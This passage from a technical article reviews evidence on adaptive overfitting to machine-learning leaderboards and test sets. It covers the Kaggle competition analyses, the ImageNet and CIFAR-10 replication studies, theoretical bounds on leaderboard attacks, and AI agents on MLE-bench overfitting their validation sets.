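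Hardt suspects that order n^(−1/2) is possible, which would match the case of models fixed in advance. But proving it would be hard, because any clear improvement on n^(−0.4) would also yield a better method for answering general adaptive questions, which researchers have sought without success.

### Researchers who behave like the Ladder

Blum and Hardt end by suggesting that analysts on an ordinary leaderboard "effectively simulate our algorithm" if each uses the holdout set only to check whether her latest model is well above her previous best. She may see the exact score of every submission, but if she ignores all except the clear improvements, her later models depend only on those few improvements. The count of transcripts then applies as if the organiser had hidden the other scores.

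This plausibly describes how many people work, but some competitors work differently. The winners of the Netflix Prize fed some 800 scores, including weak ones, into a regression. Someone who drops an idea because it made the score slightly worse also uses information that the Ladder would have withheld. Even for an analyst who fits the description perfectly, the theorem allows 22 points of error at the sizes used here. It can explain why the error need not grow quickly with the number of submissions, but not why it would be as small as a fraction of a point.

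Allouah and Duchi add that the explanation was made for a single score and can fail when a benchmark reports several, since many more submissions can then be the best on at least one of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* gives a different explanation and proves that reuse does less damage when the models make similar predictions. The Photo Quality contest fits this explanation too, because its top 50 submissions tended to fail on the same examples. Both explanations may apply to the same competitor, since someone who builds only on her clear improvements will mostly submit variations of one model.

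## 120 Kaggle competitions: how far public and final scores differ

The attacks show how wrong a public score can be, but not the typical error. Kaggle releases the public and private scores of every submission after the deadline, and in 2019 Roelofs and colleagues used this data to compare the two scores in 120 competitions. The scores mostly agreed, and even among the leading entries the gap was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Where the gap was much larger, the test set was usually tiny or the organisers had not split it at random.

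### The private score as a stand-in

The study covers classification contests that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and used a scoring rule shared by at least ten such contests. Of these, 34 were scored by accuracy, 40 by AUC, 29 by two versions of log-loss, and 17 by mean average precision, which is higher when the right answers are nearer the top of a ranked list.

Roelofs and colleagues used the private score in place of the true score. Feedback does not bias the private score, but it has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points for a model with a 20% error rate and 8,000 private labels. Competitors also had the private examples without labels and could in principle have trained on them, but Roelofs and colleagues assumed that this was not common enough to matter.

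Public and private scores can differ because of adaptive overfitting, chance, or a harder private set. If the split is random and there are enough labels, the two sets should be about equally hard. Chance is as likely to raise the public score as to lower it, whereas adaptive overfitting always makes it look too good.

### Three comparisons of accuracy

For each of the 34 accuracy contests, Roelofs and colleagues first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. The points should lie along the diagonal if there is no overfitting. If overfitting were widespread, later submissions would keep improving in public accuracy but not in private accuracy, and the trend would flatten out. In 33 of the 34 contests, a straight line through the points lay close to the diagonal, which means that gains in public accuracy came with about the same gains in private accuracy.

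A one-point gap is hard to see in that comparison because submissions range from very poor to excellent. Overfitting should also be worst among submissions with the highest public scores, so the second comparison covers only the top 10% by public accuracy. Of the contests scored by accuracy, the table lists the four with the most submissions. The last column gives a 95% margin for the public score, calculated with the union bound on the assumption that competitors wrote every submission in advance.

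| Contest | Submissions | Public labels | Private labels | Private accuracy of the top 10% | Margin if fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 696 or 249,344 | 696 or 249,343 | about the same as public | 10.1 or 0.5 points |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | about 1 point lower | 1.1 points |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | about 1 point higher | 4.7 points |
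| Cdiscount Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | about the same as public | 0.3 points |

Only in the Allstate contest did the public and private scores differ in the direction that overfitting would produce. In the speech contest, the leading entries did better on the private labels, even though competitors had made more than seven submissions for every public label. In a yes-or-no contest with a public set of that size, one attacker using 700 random lists could gain about ten points.

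The paper gives two sizes for the voting contest's test set, in two different tables. The smaller one is probably right, because Roelofs and colleagues describe one of the four plots as having visible scatter on both sides of the diagonal, and the other three contests have too many labels for chance to produce much scatter. The size affects how strong the evidence about overfitting is. With 696 labels in each of the public and private sets, a model that is right 60% of the time would typically show a gap of 2.6 points by chance, which could easily hide a point of overfitting. With some 249,000 labels in each, the typical gap would be 0.14 points, and close agreement would be strong evidence against overfitting.

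The third comparison is a statistical test. Roelofs and colleagues took a submission's total number of mistakes on the whole test set and calculated the p-value, which is the probability that a random split would produce a public–private gap at least as large as the real one. Suppose a submission gets 2,000 of 10,000 examples wrong, and the organiser splits the examples into 4,000 public and 6,000 private ones. The typical gap is 0.8 percentage points, and only about one random split in twenty would give a gap of 1.6 points or more. If chance alone caused the gaps, about 5% of submissions would have a p-value below 0.05, 10% would have one below 0.1, and so on.

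Of the four largest contests, only the voting contest came close to this pattern. In the other three, too many submissions had small p-values, so the gaps were larger than chance would explain. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, followed by all submissions, and then by each team's first submission. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, since a team makes its first submission before it receives any scores. In the speech and Cdiscount contests, the first submissions roughly fit the pattern expected from chance.

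A conference reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues therefore suggested the more precise conclusion that there is strong evidence of overfitting, and that the overfitting is mild. That is a fair reading, but the small p-values are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. The test ignores the direction of the gap, so the speech contest's leading entries got small p-values because they did better on the private labels than on the public ones. The test also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, but a whole contest shares one split, and thousands of competitors use the same few software libraries. If the split favors one kind of model, all the submissions of that kind will have similar small p-values.

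Choosing the top 10% by public accuracy also selects for luck, even if nobody has adapted their models to the public scores. In the Allstate contest, where the leading models were right about 55% of the time, this could explain a gap of at most 0.4 points. The typical chance gap for a single submission was 0.24 points. The one-point gap is about four times that, so something else must have contributed, either overfitting or a slight difference between the public and private test sets. With nearly 200,000 test examples, a gap can be statistically clear and still too small to mislead anyone about how good a model is, which is why Roelofs and colleagues call the effect small.

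They also averaged the difference, public minus private accuracy, over all the submissions in each contest. Apart from five contests with large positive differences, the averages lay between about −2 and +2 points and were roughly symmetric around zero. If adaptive overfitting had been common, most of them would have been positive. (An average over all submissions would miss a handful of heavily tuned entries, so it complements the second comparison and can't replace it.)

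### Tiny test sets and uneven splits

Three of the five exceptions had very small test sets: 90 public and 210 private labels in one contest, 209 of each in another, and 400 public and 100 private in the third. With 209 labels in each set, a model that is right 80% of the time will typically show a gap of 3.9 percentage points between its public and private scores by chance. Averaging over thousands of submissions does not remove this error when the models are similar, because the same split shifts all their scores in a similar way.

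The other two contests did not split their data randomly. DecMeg2014 used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the organisers divided them by person. In TAU Robot Surface Detection, sloping floors made some of a robot's sensor readings more informative than the organisers intended. To reduce this effect, they cut the recordings into shorter sequences and assigned separate sequences to the public and private sets.

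Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of the five as adaptive overfitting. They cite the flaws in the test sets and note that the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where overfitting should have made it grow. Most of the contests with large gaps were classroom contests, which may get less quality control than those with prize money. Based on these results, they suggest 10,000 test examples, public and private combined, as a reasonable minimum.

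Small samples also seem to be a problem in automatic tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models often did worse on new data than on the data used to tune them, especially with about 1,000 examples or fewer. The number of tuning steps did not correlate with how much performance dropped.

For the 86 contests with other scoring rules, Roelofs and colleagues could only compare plots and averages. Their p-value calculation requires only the number of mistakes, which can be worked out from an accuracy score. An overall AUC or log-loss does not show how individual predictions did, so it cannot be used to calculate how much the score would vary between random splits. Most of these contests again lay near the diagonal, with more scatter among the top 10% that might be noise or overfitting. Home Credit Default Risk did not stand out, although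 competitors made 132,097 submissions against 9,749 public labels.

The contest's design again explained most of the exceptions. Some organisers had split the public and private examples by date or supplied them in separate files, so competitors knew which were which. In a malware contest, the private set had extreme cases that the public set lacked. In a cancer-treatment contest, a team found the first test set on a public website with its labels, and the organisers had to release a second.

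Another exception is the cervical cancer contest in which Whitehill recovered the public labels. The paper attributes that contest's irregular pattern to its two-stage test set. But Whitehill's perfect public score was an extreme case of adaptive overfitting, so the two-stage design doesn't rule out that competitors also exploited the leaderboard. Still, the study's overall result would change only if it had missed many such cases.

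### Close scores and reshuffled ranks

Kaggle competitors worry more about the "shake-up", the change in ranks when the private leaderboard appears, than about gaps between public and private scores. When scores are close, teams can fall by hundreds of places without any overfitting, so Roelofs and colleagues decided against using ranks.

In a hypothetical contest with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels, 1,000 teams have true accuracies spread evenly over one percentage point. If any two of their models disagree on 10% of the examples, chance moves a team's public score by about 0.35 points relative to the others, and its private score by about 0.25. The average team would then move about 235 places between the two leaderboards, even though its score relative to the field would change by only about a third of a point.

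Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, examined a search engine leaderboard that ranked entries on 5,793 public queries, and kept another 45 queries private. When they resampled the public queries 1,000 times, the top entry stayed first in 91% of the trials and never fell below third. On the private queries, the same entry came about fourth on average by the leaderboard's own measure. Heavy tuning probably didn't cause the drop, because the institution behind the entry had made only two submissions, while others had made as many as twelve. With just 45 queries, ranks vary a great deal between samples.

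Individual competitors also see gaps between their public and private scores. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the submission with its author's best private score, 0.860, had a public score of 0.844, while a reference model scored 0.856 publicly and only 0.832 privately. The paper attributes the reference model's drop to overfitting to the public labels. That may be right, but two scores from one model aren't enough to rule out bad luck.

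Changes in rank between the public and final leaderboards, known as shake-ups, do help to find contests that deserve a closer look. Roelofs and colleagues compared their results by hand with an analysis of shake-ups by the Kaggle user Trotman, and the two generally agreed on which contests had problems.

### Higgs bosons and Walmart sales

In the 2014 Higgs Boson contest and in M5 Forecasting, the Walmart sales contest, leading teams tuned their models to the public score and then fell in the final ranking, though for different reasons.

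Physicists working with data from the ATLAS experiment at CERN organised the Higgs contest on Kaggle. Competitors had to pick out simulated decays of the Higgs boson from other particle collisions. Rousseau (2015), one of the organisers, reports in the talk *Higgs Machine Learning Challenge what now?* that 1,785 teams made 35,772 submissions, and that the test set had 100,000 public and 450,000 private collisions. Teams tried to maximise a score of roughly s/sqrt(b), where s and b are the expected numbers of real and false Higgs decays among the collisions they selected. Each team had to train a model and also choose how many collisions to select.

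Lubos Motl's team was first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Teams could submit up to five times a day, and a rival counted almost 100 submissions from Motl with three months left, in the Science 2.0 blog post *Lubos Motl Prospective Winner of Higgs Challenge*.

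The best evidence of overfitting is two curves that plot the team's score against the share of collisions selected. The public curve has a sharp peak that the private curve lacks. The same simulation produced both sets of collisions, so a real improvement should have appeared on both curves.

The team lost seven places but little of its score. In *How Machine Learning won the Higgs Boson Challenge*, Adam-Bourdarios, Cowan and colleagues report final scores between 3.76 and 3.80 for the top ten, a range of about 1%. Resampling the private data confirmed that the winner was clearly ahead and that the second and third teams were clearly ahead of the fourth. Chance could have affected the order of the second and third teams, and the order lower down. According to the paper, the top-ranking teams carefully avoided relying on the public leaderboard, which was based on too little data, and instead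 judged their models by repeated cross-validation on the training data.

The M5 teams that multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 were tuning a single number, which leaves little room for adaptive overfitting. If a team tries 100 factors and keeps the best, the union bound applies as it would to 100 models, and with a large number of sales figures, luck can explain very little of the best factor's score. If the organisers had randomly split the sales from a single period into public and private halves, a factor that improved the forecasts on the public half would almost certainly have improved them on the private half too.

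But the sales used for the private score came from a later period, without the usual June rise. Bönisch and Losaria report that some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way, while others that had not adjusted their forecasts rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The public score had been accurate for the period it covered, so the main cause was a change in the data.

This distinction depends on what one counts as an example. The M5 public set was large if each item's sales on each day are an example, but if each month is an example, the teams had fitted their multiplier to only one. The brain-recording contest had thousands of recordings but only seven people. Another reviewer of the 2019 study objected to setting that contest aside, arguing that splitting by person was the right choice for anyone who wants a model that works on new people. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting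 is especially troublesome when the data are nearly, but not fully, independent. The study's favorable result therefore applies mainly to contests with random splits, which many practical problems don't resemble.

### The 5 to 10% average

Bönisch and Losaria also give a figure for Kaggle as a whole. They found an average discrepancy of about 5 to 10% between public and private scores, and concluded that competitors' models generally hold up well on new data. For each contest, they calculated

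discrepancy = average of |public score − private score| / (highest public score − lowest public score)

and expressed it as a percentage. So 5% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by five points. In a contest with public accuracies between 50% and 90%, it means an average change of two points, up or down.

The formula uses absolute differences, so good and bad luck both increase the discrepancy instead of cancelling out. In a contest with 500 public and 500 private labels, where the typical model is right 80% of the time, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of two points, which is 5% of the range in the example. The range also depends on the worst entry. If that entry had a public accuracy of 10% instead of 50%, the reported discrepancy would halve, even though nobody else's scores had changed.

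The average also includes contests where the data changed or there was too little of it. Its highest peak, in early 2024, comes from a contest by the trading firm Optiver to predict the closing prices of hundreds of shares. The public scores were based on a fixed set of past data and became almost perfect. The private scores were based on market data from after submissions closed, and they improved only slightly. Near-perfect forecasts of share prices are hard to believe, so the competitors had probably adapted to the public data, but the private data also came from a different period. A smaller peak at the end of 2021 comes from a contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. It had only about 310 samples, and the scores were hard to distinguish from those of random submissions.

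For these reasons, the 5 to 10% figure is only a rough description of how much a competitor's score tends to change when the private leaderboard appears, whatever the cause. It is not an estimate of adaptive overfitting, or even an upper limit on it for a particular contest.

### Twenty small corrections

A competitor who changes one thing at a time can separate the causes of a difference between public and final scores better than a survey can. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) reports experiments of this kind from a Kaggle contest on measuring muscles in ultrasound images, which had only 103 public and 206 private images. Entries were scored by average error, so lower was better. Kooklan's entry finished 69th of 690.

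After the contest, Kooklan compared 65 pairs of submissions that differed in a single decision. Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the score on the private images in the same direction, but only 12 of the 21 changes smaller than 0.003 did. Of the 20 fine corrections that Kooklan tried late in the contest, 9 kept their direction, which is no better than chance.

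The late corrections in the final entry improved the public score by 0.0092 but worsened the private score by 0.0003. Kooklan had chosen them as the best of about twenty, so most of their apparent benefit was luck. They barely harmed the final result but made the public score a worse forecast of it.

The final entry scored 0.239 on the public images and 0.276 on the private ones, a gap of 0.037. The late corrections account for about a quarter of this, since the version without them already had a gap of 0.027. The cause of that remaining gap is uncertain, even with single-change comparisons. It may have come from earlier tuning, since Kooklan had also set many of the method's other constants by public score, or from harder images in the private set.

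### What the contests could not test

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that their findings cast doubt on whether limiting test set reuse makes machine learning more reliable. Their data can't settle the question, because Kaggle capped how often teams could submit. Contests with caps would show little overfitting whether the caps prevented it or were unnecessary. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar contests with and without a cap.

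The total number of submissions also overstates how much any one competitor learned. The speech contest's 24,263 submissions came from many teams, and each team received detailed feedback only on its own, so nobody could combine all those scores the way the boosting attack combines 700. But teams do learn from one another, since they share code and can see which approaches rank highly. Craswell and colleagues warn that many groups can converge on a method that suits one sample of test queries, even if no single group submits often. MS MARCO's limit of two entries a month per group doesn't prevent this.

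Incentives may matter as much as submission caps. Kaggle competitors knew that the private labels would decide the prizes, so a team that tuned too closely to the public score could expect to drop in the final ranking. There is no such penalty when the public score is what researchers publish or companies advertise. New test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 provide some evidence from outside prize contests.

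Roelofs and colleagues also left out contests in which entrants predict a number instead of a class, such as M5 and Kooklan's. They asked whether adaptive overfitting is worse in these contests, but they would have needed individual predictions to find out, because a few very wrong ones can dominate a submission's average error.

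## ImageNet: a test set reused for years

In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge, then the best-known contest in image recognition, asked a team from the Chinese search company Baidu not to take part for a year because it had used their test server too often. Competitors had to assign the object in a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, and could check their models on a server that held the labels of 100,000 test images. The rules allowed two submissions a week. In a statement on the ImageNet (2015) website, the organisers reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, more than 40 of them in five days in March. The rules would have allowed about 48 in the whole period.

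The organisers explained that a team that tests many slightly different models can keep the one with the best test score, which gives it a "small but potentially significant advantage", and can also use the scores to decide which methods to develop further. They declared Baidu's results not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked the company not to submit entries for 12 months. Ren Wu, who signed the team's reply, apologised for a mistake. Baidu then held an inquiry and, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*, dismissed a team leader who it said had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu, who lost his job, told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

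According to The Register (2015), Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. Picking the luckiest of 200 models probably doesn't explain that lead. On 100,000 images, the luckiest of 200 independent models would look about 0.18 percentage points better than it was. Baidu's models were presumably much alike, and if any two of them differed on 1% of the images, the luckiest would look only about 0.06 points better. There is no comparable estimate for the second advantage, using the test scores to steer research.

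The limit applied only to the test server. ImageNet also has 50,000 validation images with public labels. Most papers reported their accuracy on those images, and anyone could compute it as often as they liked. The same is true of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. Unlike Kaggle's contests, these two benchmarks therefore show what happens when nobody limits reuse.

### Rebuilding two test sets

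Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets by repeating the steps that had produced the old ones, then scored published models on both. They started with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, taken from a collection of 80 million images filed under search keywords. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes how they found the keyword behind each picture and kept the same mix of keywords in the new set, because some classes draw heavily on particular keywords (the most common one for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber"). One author picked about 9,000 candidates, another removed the unclear ones, and they drew about 2,000 from the rest. They ran no models until the set was finished.

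In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs from Flickr. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 images, which mixed new photographs with original validation images, and marked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who marked an image is its selection frequency. The team chose new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

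The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

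Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance accounts for only about one point of the drop. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. When Recht and his co-authors plotted new accuracy against old, the models lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

As with the Kaggle plots, a slope of one or more is evidence against adaptive overfitting, which would have flattened the line. With adaptive overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new images, because their designers had years of earlier test scores to learn from. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet instead grew from 26.4 points on the old images to 28.2 on the new ones.

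The argument has two weaknesses. Recht and colleagues point out the first themselves, that if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the slope would not show it. The second is that a slope of one is too easy a test, because harder images push the slope above one even without any overfitting. The 2019 paper offers a simple model in which each classifier has a skill and each image a difficulty. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the model gives

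Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and d measures the extra difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a d of 0.47 fits ResNet-110. It then predicts 95.3% for the best model in the table and 72.4% for the worst, close to the actual 95.5% and 73.1%. Harder images alone can thus account for the slope of 1.7. On ImageNet, the d that fits AlexNet predicts 73.7% for PNASNet, which actually scored 72.2%. With a sampling error of about one point in each new score, this is weak evidence of anything, but it leaves room for a point or two of overfitting that a slope of 1.1 would hide.

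The 2018 paper contains a more direct check, although its purpose was to see whether cross-validation would predict the drop. The team moved CIFAR-10's test images into the training set, retrained three designs, and scored them on 10,000 former training images. They did this five times, with different images each time. Researchers had mostly compared designs on the original test images, so overfitting should have made these designs do worse on the former training images. All three did slightly better. A VGG network, for example, averaged 93.8% instead of 93.0%. All the images came from the original collection, so a change in difficulty can't have masked overfitting. The check covers only three designs, and some researchers may have tuned on held-out training images too, but for CIFAR-10 it is better evidence than the slope.

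### Were the new images harder?

Recht and his co-authors concluded that the accuracy drops came mainly from slightly harder images. To test this on ImageNet, they assembled two more test sets from the same pool, using photographs that more workers had marked. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice:

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
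| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

This shows that small changes in selection can produce drops of the observed size, but not that they caused this one. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of only 0.71, so by that measure they were no easier than the matched set, yet the models scored almost 12 points higher on them. A critic could still have attributed the difference to overfitting.

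*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) resolved most of this puzzle. A frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, and the Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, so one that seven out of ten workers had marked was often less clear than that result suggested. The original images had already passed a selection of this kind, so fewer of them owed their frequency to luck. The new images were therefore harder than the original ones with the same measured frequency. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained, give or take 1.5, and that remainder could include some adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues note that overfitting is hard to separate from a change in the data when a test set is rebuilt, and easier to separate with Kaggle's random splits.

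On CIFAR-10, the team ruled out several other causes. About 800 of the original test images were near-copies of training images, but these could explain at most one point. Retuning a VGG network for the new images raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Adding half of the new images to its training data raised it by even less.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Even if all of the unexplained remainder on ImageNet were overfitting, it would be small compared with what an attacker could achieve. On 50,000 yes-or-no labels, the weighted version of the boosting attack would gain about 12.6 points from 5,200 submissions. Two possible reasons for the difference are that researchers in effect imitate the Ladder and that successful models have short descriptions. Three papers from 2019 propose further explanations.

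Image classifiers tend to fail on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* measures this tendency in 66 ImageNet models, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, models with the same accuracies would have agreed on 62%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

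Agreement between models matters because the union bound adds up each model's chance of being misjudged as if no two were ever misjudged together. When two models make the same mistakes, a sample that makes one look too good usually does the same for the other, so the sum counts much of the risk twice. For 50,000 images, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the ordinary bound covers 257,397 models fixed in advance. Accounting for the measured agreement roughly quadruples that number.

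This improvement is small because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. For the original 257,397 models, the margin shrinks only from 1 point to roughly 0.95. The paper's estimate of the number of models rises to about 100 million under the assumption that some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent. According to the paper, the true number is probably larger still, because real models also agree on the harder images.

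All of these figures are for models fixed in advance. The paper also has a theorem for adaptive submissions, under which the error for k submissions and n labels can grow like k^(1/4)/sqrt(n) instead of sqrt(k/n). With 700 submissions and 50,000 labels, this can reduce the margin from 78 points to 15, but only if every model the competitor could ever submit matches at least one model from a limited reference list on about 99.93% of examples. An average agreement of 85% among published models does not show that this condition holds.

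Similarity alone also doesn't stop an attacker. The competitor in the earlier example started from a model with 90% accuracy and randomised only the uncertain answers. Any two of those submissions agreed on about 90% of the examples, more than the ImageNet models do, yet the vote still gained four points. Similarity helps when researchers submit models for reasons other than attacking the leaderboard and the models' scores happen to move together. The paper leaves open why the models are so similar.

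### A thousand classes instead of two

ImageNet's 1,000 classes make it harder to attack than a yes-or-no contest. With more classes, the scores of random lists vary less, so the luckiest lists have a smaller advantage, and the votes for wrong answers are spread over more options. Feldman and colleagues prove that for m classes, k submissions and n labels, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels can gain at most on the order of

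the larger of sqrt(k log n / (nm)) and k log n / n

over random guessing. The first term gives the growth in proportion to m mentioned earlier. Their own attack, a weighted vote, gains at least on the order of sqrt(k/n)/m, so the number of submissions it needs grows at most like m². In simulations the number grew roughly like m^1.2 or m^1.3.

For ImageNet, the first term is larger only for the first four or so submissions. After that, the limit no longer depends on the number of classes. With the constants in the proof, the limit allows a gain of 30 points from 700 submissions, compared with 55 points with only two classes. The theorem therefore helps explain why attacks on ImageNet are weaker, but it guarantees little about the size of the error.

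Feldman and his co-authors also tested how much a good starting model helps an attacker. Their model had an accuracy of 75.1%, and they simulated 5,200 submissions against the 50,000 validation labels. Starting from the model's predicted probabilities gained only 0.42 points. Attacking just the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident gained 1.44. When they also restricted the attack to the model's two most likely classes for each image, the gain rose to 3.0 points. This restriction reduces a 1,000-class problem to a binary one, but the attack can't correctly label any image whose true class isn't among those two.

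A deliberate attack with thousands of submissions gained about three points, so an honest researcher would probably gain less by accident. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and the reshuffled images showed no overfitting there. Many of the 120 Kaggle contests were yes-or-no classification tasks, and most of those had little overfitting too.

### Analysts who forget or stop listening

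The boosting attack requires an analyst with perfect memory, because the final vote uses hundreds of old scores. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) ask how much damage an analyst can do if she uses old or new information less fully. They model her knowledge as a state that changes after each answer, and her next question depends only on that state.

A "progressive" analyst gives more weight to recent answers. In each round, the influence of everything she knew before shrinks by a factor λ, which is below one. An answer from long ago eventually has too little influence to change her next question, so only the last K answers matter. The number of possible transcripts then depends on K instead of on the whole history, and after t questions the error is at most of order

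sqrt(K log t / n), where K is about log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ)

Ignoring constants, K is about 22 if she discounts the past by 10% per round and about 460 if she discounts it by 1%. This bound holds without added noise, as long as the organiser rounds the scores slightly.

A "conservative" analyst relies mainly on her first results and responds less and less to new ones, until after K rounds new answers no longer change what she does. Zrnic and Hardt prove an error bound of order (K log t)^(1/4)/sqrt(n) for such an analyst. The bound holds only if the organiser adds noise to the answers, which ImageNet and Kaggle do not. The same mathematics covers some automatic methods. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is conservative when its steps shrink over time.

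Both results require the analyst's memory to have limited precision. With unlimited precision, she could store old scores in ever smaller decimal places, and Zrnic and Hardt prove that she could then overfit as badly as any other analyst. Limiting her to the last few questions and answers does not help either, since she could encode older answers in her new questions. Real analysts don't do this, but the possibility shows that the protection comes from the gradual loss of information.

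Nobody has measured λ for a real researcher, so the theory doesn't predict how much overfitting to expect on ImageNet. It also fits a single researcher better than a whole field, because papers preserve old scores indefinitely, and designers in 2018 were still building on networks from 2015. The Netflix Prize winners used all their old scores at once, so they were neither progressive nor conservative in the theory's sense.

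### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured what happens when researchers openly break the textbook rule against tuning hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings that a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The study used two image tasks, CIFAR-10 and the small artificial MNIST-1D, and three language tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

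For each task, the team ran each of eight model designs 30 times. Each run split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets, drew 30 random combinations of settings, and trained a model with each, for a total of 36,000 models across all tasks. In every run, the team picked the model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, then compared their test scores. The difference is the gain from tuning on the test set.

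| Task | Test examples, roughly | Average gain, by design | Runs with no gain | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 48% | none |
| CoLA | 1,760 | 0.2 to 0.9 points | 20% | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% | one neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D | 740 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% | none |
| RTE | 510 | 1.3 to 2.8 points | 26% | none |

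(The sizes for CIFAR-10 and MRPC are estimates based on the proportions in the other three tasks.)

The gain was largest on the smallest test set and smallest on the largest, as one would expect from luck. If the 30 models in a run had been equally good and had made independent mistakes, picking the best test score would have gained about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on RTE. The real gains were well below this because some settings were clearly better than others and scored best on both the validation and test sets. In nearly all the runs with no gain, the same model had the best validation score and the best test score.

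Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 images that Recht's team had collected. Apart from random variation, the models picked by test score did no better on these images than those picked by validation score, so the small gain had been luck.

The rankings barely changed because tuning on the test set raised every design's score by a similar amount. Fregonara and his co-authors conclude that tuning this way is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and they want researchers to report it openly. That condition matters because on RTE, MRPC and MNIST-1D, the second-best design would have taken first place if its designers had tuned on the test set and the leader's had not. The Baidu case raised the same problem, since the other teams had kept to two submissions a week.

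The study also tested a mild form of reuse. The team drew all 30 combinations at random without looking at any scores, so the union bound covers them, and only the final choice depended on the test labels. The experiment therefore measured the first advantage that the ImageNet organisers described, keeping the best of many similar models. It didn't measure the second, which a researcher also gains by studying 30 scores, designing 30 new models in response and continuing for months.

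## AI agents that query a validation set hundreds of times

At Kaggle's usual five submissions a day, scoring 500 models takes 100 days, but an AI agent can score that many in one day. The agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it write a training program, run it, read the score and revise the program without human help. Agents also allow experiments that nobody could run on people, because a researcher can't forget a test score after seeing it. With an agent, an experimenter can start a fresh copy and decide exactly what information to pass on to it.

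### Searches on MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a common test for these agents, uses 75 old Kaggle contests and compares each agent's final submission with the human entries on the private leaderboard. Chan and colleagues avoided the public leaderboards because they had found that Kaggle submissions sometimes overfit to them. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original contest. Each agent has 24 hours. AIDE, an agent program built for Kaggle-style problems, could produce up to 500 candidate solutions in that time. The agent can use a server to check that its file has the right format, but the server returns no score, so the agent has to hold back some of its training data as a validation set, which it can query without limit.

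In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran AIDE on the 22 easiest contests and tracked two medal rates over the 24 hours, one based on the agent's validation scores and one on the real test scores. The validation-based rate kept rising, while the test-based rate levelled off and even fell slightly. The researchers then used test scores instead of validation scores to choose the final solution from all those an agent had built. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method, and they describe this gap as systematic overfitting.

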